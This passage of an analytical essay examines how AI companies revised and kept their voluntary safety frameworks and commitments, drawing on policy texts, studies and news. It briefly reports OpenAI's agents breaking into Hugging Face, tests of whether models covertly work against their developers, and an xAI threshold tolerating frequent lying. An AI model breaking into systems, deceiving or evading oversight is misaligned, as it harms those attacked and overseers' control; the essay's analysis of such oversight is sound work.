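| 3.0, February 2026 | Regular risk reports; outside review in some cases; public safety goals | The promise to pause regardless of what others do |
| 3.1, April 2026 | Mostly clarification | Mostly clarification |
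| 3.2, April 2026 | An independent trust can demand outside review | Nothing |
| 3.3, May 2026 | Mostly clarification | Mostly clarification |
| 3.4, July 2026 | Anthropic must disclose each cut it makes in a public report | Fewer employees see the complete reports; narrower threshold for automated research |

Most of the loosening in 2024 looks like learning from experience. Anthropic said that a three-month cycle made its staff rush assessments when they should have been improving the tests. Anthropic (2026) admits on its policy updates page that it finished one round three days late, and that its tests in one area were not designed to provide the sixfold safety margin specified in its first policy. Nobody knew how to measure such a margin with confidence, so the company removed the number, as a firm with no rivals might also have done.

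Version 2.2 is harder to interpret. Anthropic weakened the level 3 security standard in the same month that it first activated level 3 safeguards. It argued that the main danger at this level came from many people misusing a model, not from an employee stealing it, and that few employees were capable of theft anyway. That may well be right, but a company that found the old standard too expensive could have made the same argument, and the changelog entry includes no cost figures that would help an outsider judge whether expense was the reason.

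### What version 3.0 changed

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on February 24, replaced the single list of requirements with two. The first covers what Anthropic plans to do regardless of other companies' actions. The second covers what it thinks the entire industry should do, and Anthropic does not commit to following it if other companies don't. Most of the old policy's strict standards are now in the second list.

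Two new kinds of document replace some of the old policy's functions. A Frontier Safety Roadmap sets public goals, which Anthropic grades itself on but does not treat as hard commitments. Risk Reports, due every three to six months, explain the dangers of Anthropic's current models and why the company thinks the benefits justify them. An outside reviewer must examine a report if it both covers a "highly capable" model (one past the threshold for automated AI research) and has had so much removed from its public version that readers could not judge it.

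Only part of the pause remains, in an appendix on competitors that covers three cases in version 3.4. If Anthropic has or will soon have a highly capable model and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that the risk of catastrophe is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make that argument, it will match or exceed their precautions, delaying if necessary. If one competitor adopts a clearly better safeguard at a comparable cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to catch up, but won't necessarily delay.

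The first case is close to the race model's result for teams that know one another's abilities, where the leader can take as many precautions as its lead allows. The appendix does not require a delay in the model's most dangerous situation, when several companies are equally advanced and at least one is careless. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing then too, but the company would still make that decision at the time, which is the problem Kydland and Prescott identified in plans that nobody has to honor.

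Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the rewrite. First, the thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests were too weak to show that the risk was high. Slower laboratory trials ended after newer models had arrived. Second, the political climate had turned against regulation. Third, the higher safety levels might be impossible for one company to reach alone. According to a RAND report it cited, the strongest grade of security for model files is not currently possible and would probably need help from the national security community.

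It also said it had rejected the option of setting easy requirements for levels 4 and 5, which would have kept the pause promise in writing but made it meaningless.

The policy itself adds that if a careful developer stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic says this situation "has not yet arisen" but looks likely enough to prepare for. The company therefore justified the change by what rivals might do, without naming a rival or citing anything one had done.

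### Was it a broken promise?

Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who follows the AI companies closely, wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many people had relied on Anthropic's old promises when making important decisions, and that Anthropic broke them. He also thought the new version was built around flexibility, so its exact wording mattered less than it would in an ordinary commitment. Nathan Calvin of Encode, a group that campaigns for AI legislation, later included the policy rewrite in a list of reasons to doubt the company, which Mowshowitz reproduces in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. Calvin added that Anthropic had created a separate, weaker framework for complying with the law, with no binding rules on models it uses internally.

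Defenders were right that the policy's text allowed for such a change. But Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) opens by describing the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" dangerous models without adequate safeguards. A job applicant who read only that sentence would have thought the promise was firmer than someone who also read the footnotes would have. Anthropic is responsible for that difference because it wrote both parts.

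GovAI took a more favorable view, because it thought a company does better to be honest about its constraints than to keep commitments it will not follow. This is persuasive if the old promise was bound to fail. It is less persuasive if the promise made failure more damaging for Anthropic, because an employee or a journalist could have held the company to the old wording when it mattered, and now they can't. Anthropic says the old policy worked this way at level 3, where having to comply made it develop better filters for biological and chemical weapons content.

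Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, answered Calvin with a list of choices that had hurt the company, including aggressive filtering of biology questions, the delay of a model called Mythos, a refusal to sell to companies based in China, and a clash with the US Department of War. Mowshowitz agreed that these had hurt the company considerably but thought that circumstances had forced several of them. The list shows that Anthropic sometimes makes sacrifices that rivals avoid, but not that it would have kept its promise to pause.

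Anthropic changed the promise before it had to act on it. The company said it wanted to restructure the policy before its models reached the higher levels, and nobody in the dispute pointed to a model that Anthropic should have stopped under the old text but didn't. Whether Anthropic broke the promise or withdrew it matters a lot to people who took jobs because of the promise, but it doesn't affect the prediction.

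### The threshold arrives

The missing clause began to matter nine months later. On November 10, 2026, Anthropic told prospective shareholders that it had met its threshold for automated AI research, according to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), a newsletter article that quotes the company's filings and is co-signed by a bot. Playtech's *Anthropic a declanșat alarma privind inteligența artificială capabilă să se îmbunătățească singură* ("Anthropic has raised the alarm about AI that can improve itself"), a Romanian report drawing on Gizmodo, gives the same sequence of filings.

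A company meets this threshold if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. It also meets the threshold if it observes or expects AI progress at double the earlier rate, plausibly because AI is doing much of the research, and in a way that seems likely to speed up further. Doubling the rate is a demanding condition. If computing power and better methods together used to multiply a model's effective scale by 9 in a year, the doubled rate would multiply it by 81, which is two years' growth at the earlier rate.

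Anthropic based its determination on what it expected of future models and on its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which drew on unpublished company data, had already found it plausible that the models of mid-July had crossed the threshold, though it agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low. According to Zinner, METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from the private figures, but most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned toward thinking the threshold had not been crossed by then.

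Anthropic had changed the definition on July 8, one week before the date that the reviewed report covered. The new wording excluded cases where AI research tools were speeding up progress but the overall pace stayed constant or fell. The simpler explanation for the change is that the idea is hard to define, rather than that the company was trying to avoid meeting the threshold. Anthropic declared the threshold met four months later, which it could have avoided by setting it higher.

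Anthropic's old policy required specified safeguards for a model at a comparable threshold, and the company had promised to stop if they were missing. The current policy calls instead for ambitious security research, complete records of critical AI development, systematic checks on how Claude models behave, and published findings with outside review. Co-founder Sam McCandlish said in a statement that the company would report in the coming weeks on where it stood against its policy (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026).

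The looser system has produced some work. Anthropic set a goal of building an automated method for breaking its own safeguards that would beat all the participants in its public bounty program. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company met this goal in October, almost three months early.

At the end of November, Amodei also announced a 14-day wait before Anthropic uses a new model to improve later ones, and a delay in training the next model. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that he had recommended 60 to 90 days. The market-failure view predicts this gap between the wait a company will impose on itself and the one it would like to see applied generally. But Anthropic slowed down even after dropping its promise to pause, so the text of a framework is an imperfect guide to conduct.

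### OpenAI's Preparedness Framework

OpenAI published the first version of its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, three months after Anthropic's policy. It graded models as low, medium, high or critical risk in four areas: cybersecurity, persuasion, autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. OpenAI would not release a model that still scored high after safeguards, or continue developing one that still scored critical.

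In April 2025, OpenAI simplified its safety framework, keeping only two levels, High and Critical. A High model needs sufficient safeguards before release, and a Critical model needs them during development as well. OpenAI removed persuasion from its list of tracked dangers, saying it would handle that through its usage rules, and added AI that improves itself. It also began to study whether models might hide their abilities in tests or undermine their own safeguards, but did not yet attach fixed requirements to those dangers.

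The revision also added a clause that lets OpenAI reduce its own requirements in an area if another leading developer releases a dangerous system without comparable safeguards there. OpenAI must first confirm that the situation is real, judge that the change would not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm, and tell the public. It must also remain more protective than the other developer.

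These conditions make the clause stricter than the white knight clause that Campos had criticized in 2023. But requiring a company to stay more careful than the least careful developer is a weak standard, because that developer's conduct sets it. Suppose three companies adopt the clause and a fourth, with no framework, releases a system with no safeguards. Each of the three could then drop most of its protections and still comply. The requirement not to add to overall risk wouldn't help much, since a company could argue, perhaps correctly, that the fourth company's release had already done the damage. A single reckless developer could therefore cause a bad result under this kind of rule, whereas the race model can reach one without any reckless developer.

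In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework, after its agents broke into Hugging Face and tests of an unreleased model called Astra suggested it might reach the Critical level for cyberattacks. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports that much of the document dated from 2023 and that the company was applying tougher safeguards than before. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20 percent to its computing overhead. The system should raise an alarm within 30 minutes of worrying behavior, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident*.

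Two weeks after that announcement, OpenAI applied the existing framework to Astra. In *Path to Astra*, it classified the model as Critical, the first to reach that level, and said that the model needed stronger safeguards. The Critical category, an expensive one that OpenAI had kept through the 2025 revision, therefore did have consequences once a model reached it. Around the same time, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team that assessed these risks. OpenAI disputed this and said that the team remained (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

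This tightening required a real sacrifice from OpenAI, and the prediction does not account for it. OpenAI acted after an accident that embarrassed it publicly, so competition may have delayed the action but did not prevent it. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* names the break-in and the evidence about Astra as the two developments that had underscored the growing risk.

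### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Google DeepMind published its first framework in May 2024. Meta and Elon Musk's xAI followed in February 2025. The table covers the versions the three companies published through 2025.

| Company and date | Tightened | Loosened or left open |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, May 2024 | First version, with danger levels for autonomy, biology, cyberattacks and AI research | Most of the matching safeguards still to be settled |
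| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Recommended security grades for each danger level; an approach to models that deceive their makers | Google's adoption may depend on whether other developers adopt similar measures |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | New level for harmful manipulation; safety reviews before some large internal uses | The dependence on other developers |
| Meta, February 2025 | First version; Meta stops development if a critical risk can't be reduced | A model counts as critical only if it would "uniquely" enable the harm |
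| xAI, February 2025 | Draft for future models | Few specific thresholds |
| xAI, August 2025 | Final version with numerical limits | One limit tolerates lying in just under half of the cases on a test of honesty |

Google added its clause in February 2025, two months before OpenAI added one and a year before Anthropic's version 3.0. Google argued that some safeguards do society little good unless every relevant developer applies them. This is the strongest form of the economic case for conditional promises. For example, securing one company's model files achieves little if a thief can steal an equally dangerous model from another company.

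Meta's clause takes rivals into account less openly. If a competitor has already released a model that can do the same damage, Meta's own model no longer uniquely enables it, so a rival's carelessness loosens Meta's standard even though the clause doesn't mention rivals. At the time, Meta let others download and modify its most capable models. The test suited this practice because a company can't recall a file that thousands of people have copied.

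Google and OpenAI had already made their safety commitments conditional by February 2026, which complicates GovAI's worry that others would follow Anthropic's example. Anthropic could as easily have been following them, although its earlier footnote about other developers makes it hard to say who copied whom.

### Learning, missing laws or competition

Companies may have loosened their frameworks because the early versions didn't work. This explains several changes, including the dropped safety margin, the longer testing cycle and probably the revised definitions of automated research. It does not explain very well why Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause. Ambiguous thresholds are a reason to write clearer ones. When Anthropic could not tell whether a model had passed a threshold, it applied the stricter safeguards as a precaution, so uncertainty had not made the policy unworkable at level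 3. Anthropic also says it met level 3 alone and at reasonable cost. It withdrew the promise when it expected the next levels to cost much more.

The absence of regulation is a better explanation, and it is compatible with the market-failure view. Anthropic had hoped that governments would have joined in by the time the requirements became too heavy for one company. They didn't, and Anthropic faced the problem that Askell and colleagues had described in 2019, in which a careful company loses heavily if others do not follow. The event also supports the government-failure view, whose proponents can accept this account and add that the plan failed because it relied on officials.

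Political pressure could also have changed the frameworks directly, if companies feared that strict policies would annoy an administration hostile to regulation. Anthropic cited the political climate as a reason to expect no help, not as a threat. It had also been willing to clash with the Department of War, so it seems unlikely to have quietly rewritten its safety policy to please Washington. Outsiders can't tell from the other companies' published frameworks whether political pressure changed them.

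In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) makes the best case that competition can also strengthen safety practices. He accepts that a commercial race to the bottom "is very real" but says a "Race to the Top" counteracts it. He asks recruits who choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down, and says those companies then take an interest in it. OpenAI's framework did appear within three months of Anthropic's, and some companies installed similar filters for biological weapons content. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic also encourages others to race toward more powerful AI, and that its idea of "the top" is still far too low.

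Events support Amodei's argument more for some practices than for others. Companies mostly tightened reporting, testing and definitions of new dangers, which cost little compared with halting development. The filters cost more. Anthropic has kept them since May 2025 and promised to maintain or improve them, but several rivals run similar ones, so Anthropic no longer bears this limit alone. Halting development costs the most, and Anthropic withdrew its promise to do so, while OpenAI and Google both made their safeguards depend on what other companies do.

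### Verdict on prediction 1

The prediction that companies loosen costly limits their rivals do not share was correct, mainly because of Anthropic. Its promise to pause lasted 29 months and never required a pause, and the company dropped it before reaching the expensive safety levels. Several companies were competing closely, as the theory requires. Google and OpenAI fit the prediction less well, since they gave themselves permission to relax their requirements but kept most of them. The result for Meta and xAI is undecided, because neither had an older, stricter framework that rivals did not follow.

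Anthropic revised its policy eight times in under three years, and by the table above, five of the revisions loosened something and five tightened something. Anyone who knew that companies often amend voluntary policies would have expected some loosening, so only the loss of the central promise is strong evidence for the market-failure view. If a forecaster with no theory had given that loss a 40 percent chance by the end of 2026, and a believer in the market-failure view had given it 80 percent, their Brier scores would be 0.36 and 0.04. The likelihood ratio of 2 would move a reader from even odds on the market-failure view to 67 percent.

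Anthropic's stated reason deserves a little extra weight because it matches the mechanism the theory had predicted. But a company that found its promise inconvenient would also prefer to blame its rivals, and Anthropic wrote that the situation it feared had not happened yet.

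## Whether companies kept their voluntary commitments

Companies can rewrite a safety framework whenever they like, and anyone can read the changes. Their promises to governments have mostly kept their original wording, so the test for those is whether the companies did what they promised. Prediction 2 is that companies keep unchecked promises where doing so is easy and visible, and neglect them where it is burdensome or hidden. The fullest evidence concerns the commitments companies made to the White House in 2023.

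### Sixteen companies and eight commitments

Seven companies signed the White House's eight voluntary commitments in July 2023, eight more followed in September, and Apple joined in July 2024. All 16 agreed to attack their own models to find weaknesses (red-teaming), share information about risks, protect model weights (the files that make up a trained model), reward outsiders who report flaws, label AI-generated audio and images, publish reports on their models, study harms to society, and apply AI to problems such as cancer and climate change. The White House set up no way to check whether the companies kept these commitments.

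*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each quoted from the original text. The commitment on model weights became three indicators: whether the company stores the weights securely, whether it has a program to detect insider threats, and whether it limits access to staff who need it. Two of the researchers separately scored each of the 480 company-indicator pairs. They agreed on 363, about 76 percent, and the whole team settled the rest. A company earned a point only if its own documents, published by December 31, 2024, showed that it had done what the indicator described.

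The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI came first with 83 percent, or 25 of the 30 indicators, followed by Anthropic with 80, Google with 77 and Microsoft with 73. Apple came last with 13 percent. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, the industry's safety association, averaged 74 percent, and the other ten companies averaged 41. Companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69 percent, and those that signed in September averaged 45. Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signers already worked in ways that suited the commitments. If so, a high score doesn't mean that signing changed anything, and the study didn't compare the signers with similar companies that hadn't signed.

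The averages for each commitment are more directly relevant to the prediction. The table's scores come from the study, and its last two columns are rough judgments about each task.

| Commitment | Average score | Cost to the company | Visible to outsiders? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labeling AI-generated audio and images | 92% | Moderate | Yes |
| Public reports on models | 64% | Low, except for safety tests | Yes |
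| Research on harms to society | 55% | Moderate | Partly |
| Sharing information on risks | 53% | Low | Mostly not |
| Red-teaming | 35% | Moderate | Only if the company publishes |
| Work on society's greatest problems | 35% | Low | Yes |
| Rewards for outsiders who report flaws | 34% | Low | Yes |
| Model-weight security | 17% | High | No |

The top score overstates the companies' performance, because half of them make no audio or image models and passed automatically. Among the eight that do, the average was 84 percent, still the highest in the table. The bottom score, for model-weight security, is less certain. The paper's abstract gives an average of 17 percent, with 11 companies at zero, but its detailed table lists the data company Palantir as meeting all three security indicators, which raises the average to 23 percent. Model-weight security ranks last on either figure.

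The two ends of the table fit the prediction, but the middle doesn't. Rewarding people who report flaws costs little and works only if people know about the reward, yet eight companies scored zero on it. Wang and colleagues connect this to earlier findings that company policies discourage outside research by leaving researchers exposed to lawsuits. Companies may object more to what outsiders find than to paying them. None of the 16 companies earned the point for helping citizens understand AI, another inexpensive and visible promise, but that probably reflects vague wording and strict grading more than neglect.

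### When a zero means secrecy

A zero in this study means the researchers found no adequate public evidence. Only one of the eight commitments, the one on public reports, required companies to publish anything. A company that protects its model weights well has a good reason not to describe its security measures, since the description might help a thief. It may also lack permission to reveal what it has shared with a government or another company.

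Counting a promise as kept only when a company publishes evidence weakens the test of whether companies neglect promises that outsiders can't easily check. Suppose 60 percent of companies keep a promise to test their models and 60 percent keep a promise to secure them. If 90 percent of those that keep the testing promise publish evidence, but only 30 percent of those that keep the security promise do, the scores will be 54 and 18 percent. Companies would appear to neglect security, although they kept both promises equally often.

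Secrecy probably doesn't explain the whole gap. Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI each published enough to earn two of the three security points, so companies can disclose something without revealing much sensitive information. Companies with strong security also have a reason to advertise it to customers, so silence is weak evidence of a problem.

The commitment to publish reports avoids the difficulty, because a company that published nothing did not keep it. All 16 companies reported what their models could do, but only seven reported on risks to society, and only five (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) reported the results of safety evaluations. All of these reports would be equally visible, so visibility can't explain the difference. Describing a model's abilities helps to sell it, while a safety evaluation requires staff and may reveal something embarrassing.

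This is the study's best evidence for the prediction, though the companies have a defense. The July 2023 text applied only to models more powerful than any then on the market. Read literally, it required nothing of an early signer that never built such a model, but Wang and colleagues scored each company's main model anyway.

### The Seoul deadline and the quality of the frameworks

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies from several countries promised to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. Writing a document takes little effort, and anyone can check whether it exists, so the prediction implies that nearly all of the companies would publish one.

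Most companies kept their commitment to publish a safety framework, many at the last moment or later. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024) counted four published frameworks in September 2024. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) counted at least 12 published or announced by November 2025, more than half of them from 2025. Meta and xAI published theirs in the month of the deadline, the Paris summit, though xAI's was only a draft. The number in place on the day of the summit was therefore between four and 12.

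*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) lists 12 companies that had published a framework and six that had promised one but not published it: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. Both lists include companies that joined after the Seoul summit. Of the original 16, ten had published and four had not, while IBM and Samsung appear on neither list. Mistral and Zhipu, now called Z.ai, still had no framework in July 2026, 17 months after the deadline. Most companies eventually kept this promise, which was easy to meet and publicly visible, but those that ignored the deadline faced no obvious penalty.

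Stelling and colleagues, most of them at the French nonprofit SaferAI, also graded the 12 frameworks on 65 criteria borrowed from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Their co-author Campos had criticized scaling policies in 2023. They scored each criterion from 0 to 100 percent and gave less credit for phrases such as "we may consider" than for firm promises. Anthropic scored highest at 34 percent, followed by OpenAI at 33. Third place went to G42, an Emirati company whose framework SaferAI had helped to write. The median was 18 percent, and Cohere scored lowest at 8. Anthropic's grade is for version 2.2 of its policy, which predates the 2026 rewrite.

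The standard is deliberately far above current practice, so a low score alone is not very informative. The companies' own best work is a better benchmark. A company that copied the strongest provisions found among the 12 would score 54 percent, three times the median. The gap was widest for governance, where copying would give 75 percent against a median of 20 percent. Seven of the 12 companies scored zero for involving internal auditors, and the median score for having an executive in charge of risk was also zero. Such rules are easy to write, and they would give someone inside the company the standing to object to a launch.

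The grades measure how firmly a company promised, not whether it kept its promise. xAI's framework committed it to sharing evaluation results, but the company released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a model card, a short document reporting a model's tests and limits. Grok 4's results on cyberattack tests exceeded the numerical danger thresholds in xAI's draft framework. The final version, published in August, omitted those thresholds.

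The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is broader and more recent. Seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence up to June 3, 2026. According to eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026), Anthropic came first with 2.66 points, a C+, followed by OpenAI with 2.28 and Google DeepMind with 2.01, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The top three received grades between B- and B+ for information sharing, but D or D+ for "existential safety," which covers plans to keep AI from escaping human control.

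That contrast fits the prediction, but the low grades reflect scientific difficulty as well as cost, because nobody yet knows how to control such systems. The graders were also likely to be strict, since the institute had campaigned in 2023 for a pause in AI development and the panel included the founder of the advocacy group Encode. The institute's ranking is easier to trust than its grades, because SaferAI and Wang et al. used different methods and also put Anthropic and OpenAI in the top two places.

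### Three disputed promises

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a "superalignment" team to work out how to control AI much smarter than people. It promised this work 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then, spread over four years. Jan Leike, who led the team with Ilya Sutskever, resigned in May 2024 and complained that the team had struggled to get computing power, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Fortune reported, citing unnamed people familiar with the team, that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests and never gave it anything close to 20 percent. The Decoder later reported that Sam Altman had reaffirmed a pledge to devote at least 20 percent of OpenAI's computing resources to safety measures.

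Altman's version is easier to satisfy. "Safety measures" can include filters and tests that OpenAI needs in order to sell its products, whereas the superalignment team did research that might not pay off for years. OpenAI has not published the breakdown that would show whether it met either version. The original promise technically runs until July 2027, and the amount promised becomes a smaller share of OpenAI's computing power as the total grows. If that total grew tenfold after 2023, a fifth of the 2023 amount would be only 2 percent of it. OpenAI could still keep the letter of the promise at little expense, which makes breaking it harder to excuse. This remains the clearest case of a promise that was expensive to keep and hard for outsiders to check, and it went badly.

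Google's promise to report on new models was easier to keep and to check. It released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public in March 2025 without a model card and published a short one about three weeks later. Google told TechCrunch that it considered the release experimental, had tested the model for safety, and would publish the card when the model became generally available. Critics called the first card thin, and in August 60 British parliamentarians signed a letter accusing the company of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google replied that it was honoring them. The delay mattered because people were already using the model, but outsiders noticed the missing card within days, and Google did produce it.

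California's transparency law, SB 53, turned a voluntary promise into a legal duty. It requires the largest AI developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, with fines of up to $1 million for each violation. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken the law when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model. OpenAI was treating the model as High risk for cyberattacks, and the group argued that the company's framework therefore required safeguards against the model acting contrary to its developers' intentions. OpenAI told Fortune it was confident it had complied. It called the framework's wording ambiguous and said the safeguards were necessary only when a model combined High cyber ability with the ability to work alone for long periods, which it believed this model lacked.

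OpenAI may be right about what it meant by the sentence, but it chose the wording. A law that punishes a company for breaking its own rules gives it a reason to write vague ones, which may help keep SaferAI's grades low. Stelling and colleagues note that nobody yet knows what legally counts as a violation. The $1 million fine is also small, about 0.015 percent of the $6.6 billion that investors put into OpenAI in late 2024. Still, the state sued the company in November 2026, after that summer's agent incidents.

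### Lessons from the chemical industry

Chemical companies tried self-regulation on a larger scale a generation earlier. In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, and the public turned against the industry. The American trade association responded by requiring its members to adopt Responsible Care, a set of codes on pollution, safety and dealings with neighbors. At first no outsider checked whether members followed the codes, and the association did not punish those that fell short.

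Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested the program in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000). They compared members with other chemical companies from 1987 to 1996, using the Toxics Release Inventory, a federal database in which American factories must report their emissions of listed chemicals. Companies that polluted more were more likely to join. After the program began, members did not reduce their pollution faster than non-members, and some evidence suggested they reduced it more slowly. King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation is hard to sustain without explicit penalties, because a company can benefit from the reputation of membership while others do the work.

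The study had two advantages over any test of the AI commitments. It compared members with outsiders, and it measured what factories released instead of what companies chose to publish. The law required companies to report those releases to a public database, and no similar database exists for AI safety testing or the security of model weights.

Responsible Care attracted the heavier polluters, whereas the AI companies that score best were among the first to make the White House commitments. This is a mild reason for optimism about AI, since it suggests the early signers wanted more than a better reputation. But the scores measure disclosure, and the best-known companies disclose the most. The chemical association later began to require outside certification, a reform that AI companies adopted sooner.

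### Letting outsiders check

Homewood and colleagues (2025) proposed the most direct remedy in *Third-Party Compliance Reviews for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*. An independent body would use interviews and internal documents that the public does not see to examine whether a company was following its own framework. This would make it easier for outsiders to tell whether the company was keeping its promise. Reviews would also cost money and create new ways for secrets to leak, and they might embarrass the company, so the paper offers versions that range from minimal to comprehensive.

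Since GPT-4, OpenAI had given independent groups early versions of its models to test. But testing a finished model does not show whether the company kept its commitments while building it. In September 2026 Anthropic promised to bring in evaluators with access like an employee's, and Altman said that OpenAI would do the same.

Anthropic went first, giving six METR employees office space, company hardware and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of its own risk assessors, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. OpenAI signed agreements with METR and three other organizations on November 16. The table compares the terms.

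| Evaluator and company | What it examines | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | No customer data, legal documents or model architecture; Anthropic can require narrow redactions |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Four months; OpenAI chooses which staff it may interview |
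| METR at OpenAI | Bad behavior in the company's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training that rewards a model for successful actions | That run only; a second assessment is not yet agreed |
| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks; no public results on models used only inside the company |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The inner workings of models during training | Findings go mainly to OpenAI's own researchers |

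The evaluators have some power. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo may tell readers how the cuts affect its conclusions. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI will share source code, training data and monitoring systems where an evaluation needs them. OpenAI connects the agreements to the White House Accord it signed in September.

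Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI controls much of what the evaluators may see, and that the terms differ sharply between evaluators. The magazine discloses that its parent organization has sued OpenAI, but OpenAI itself acknowledged in a footnote that METR's task was narrower than METR had proposed. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* welcomes the agreements and calls the four groups good choices, but concludes that the access is "nothing like employee level." Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired agreed that the company was retreating from Altman's pledge. One of them, Mikita Balesni, recalled asking colleagues why they were haggling with auditors over access that Altman had already publicly promised.

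Mowshowitz's most important point is that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. Homewood and colleagues had proposed that check, and METR's role at Anthropic comes closer to it. Reuters had reported that both companies initially wanted significant control over what evaluators could publish, and Anthropic gave up more of it. The two companies face much the same competition, so competition can't explain why Anthropic agreed to more.

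The agreements are still evidence against a strict version of the market-failure view. Both companies accepted burdens that no law required, including the risk that evaluators will publish bad news. But they did so after a summer of public accidents, and they chose their own evaluators. OpenAI calls its agreements a first phase and may expand them.

### Verdict on prediction 2

The prediction was right about cost. Within a single commitment on public reporting, where secrecy can't explain a failure to comply, 16 companies described their models' abilities but only five published safety evaluations. The superalignment promise and xAI's missing model card also support the prediction. The weak scores for flaw-reporting rewards and the Seoul signers that never wrote a framework count against it, because those promises were also cheap and visible.

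It is unclear whether companies kept the promises that the public cannot check. Model-weight security has the lowest score in the study, but the score would be low even if every company had excellent security and did not disclose it. Outside evaluators could settle this for Anthropic and perhaps OpenAI, but nobody has arranged such an evaluation for most of the other signatories.

Even the cost pattern, which the market-failure view predicted correctly, is only modest evidence for that view. Companies in most industries do the cheap and visible things first, as they did under Responsible Care, the chemical industry's voluntary program. If a forecaster with no theory had given the pattern a 70 percent chance and a believer in the market-failure view had given it 90 percent, their Brier scores would be 0.09 and 0.01. The likelihood ratio of about 1.3 would raise a reader's confidence in the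 view from 50 to 56 percent.

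## Investors and control of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI

A company keeps its safety promises only as long as the people running it want to. OpenAI and Anthropic therefore each gave a mission-bound body the power to choose some or all of the company's directors. Prediction 3 is that the need for capital weakens such a body's control. That need has been very large. According to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026), Anthropic raised more than $107 billion in its initial public offering on November 19, 2026, and no company had ever raised more in one.

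### How a mission drifts

In *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value* (2017), the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales described "amoral drift," in which a company comes to act less ethically than its shareholders want. Suppose a company's shares are worth $100 if it runs its factory cleanly and $110 if it pollutes, and that every shareholder would give up $20 a share to prevent the pollution. In a vote, they would all choose the clean factory. Then a buyer who plans to pollute offers $105 a share. Each small shareholder knows that refusing will almost certainly not stop the sale and may leave them with a few shares in a company someone else controls. So they all sell, although none of them wants the factory to pollute.

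The law can push directors the same way. In La Nación's *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, Berkeley law professor Stavros Gadinis gives the example of Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter. Musk's offer was so far above the valuation by Twitter's advisers that the directors would have violated their duty to shareholders by rejecting it, even if they had thought him the wrong owner.

A mission-bound body prevents anyone from buying control of the company without that body's consent. Roberto Tallarita, a law professor at Harvard, applied the idea of amoral drift to AI companies in *AI Is Testing the Limits of Corporate Governance* (2023), and doubted that unusual boards would be enough to hold back the profit motive. An AI company needs billions of dollars for chips, and it needs researchers whom every rival would like to hire. Even without a vote, investors can refuse to fund the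 next round and researchers can leave.

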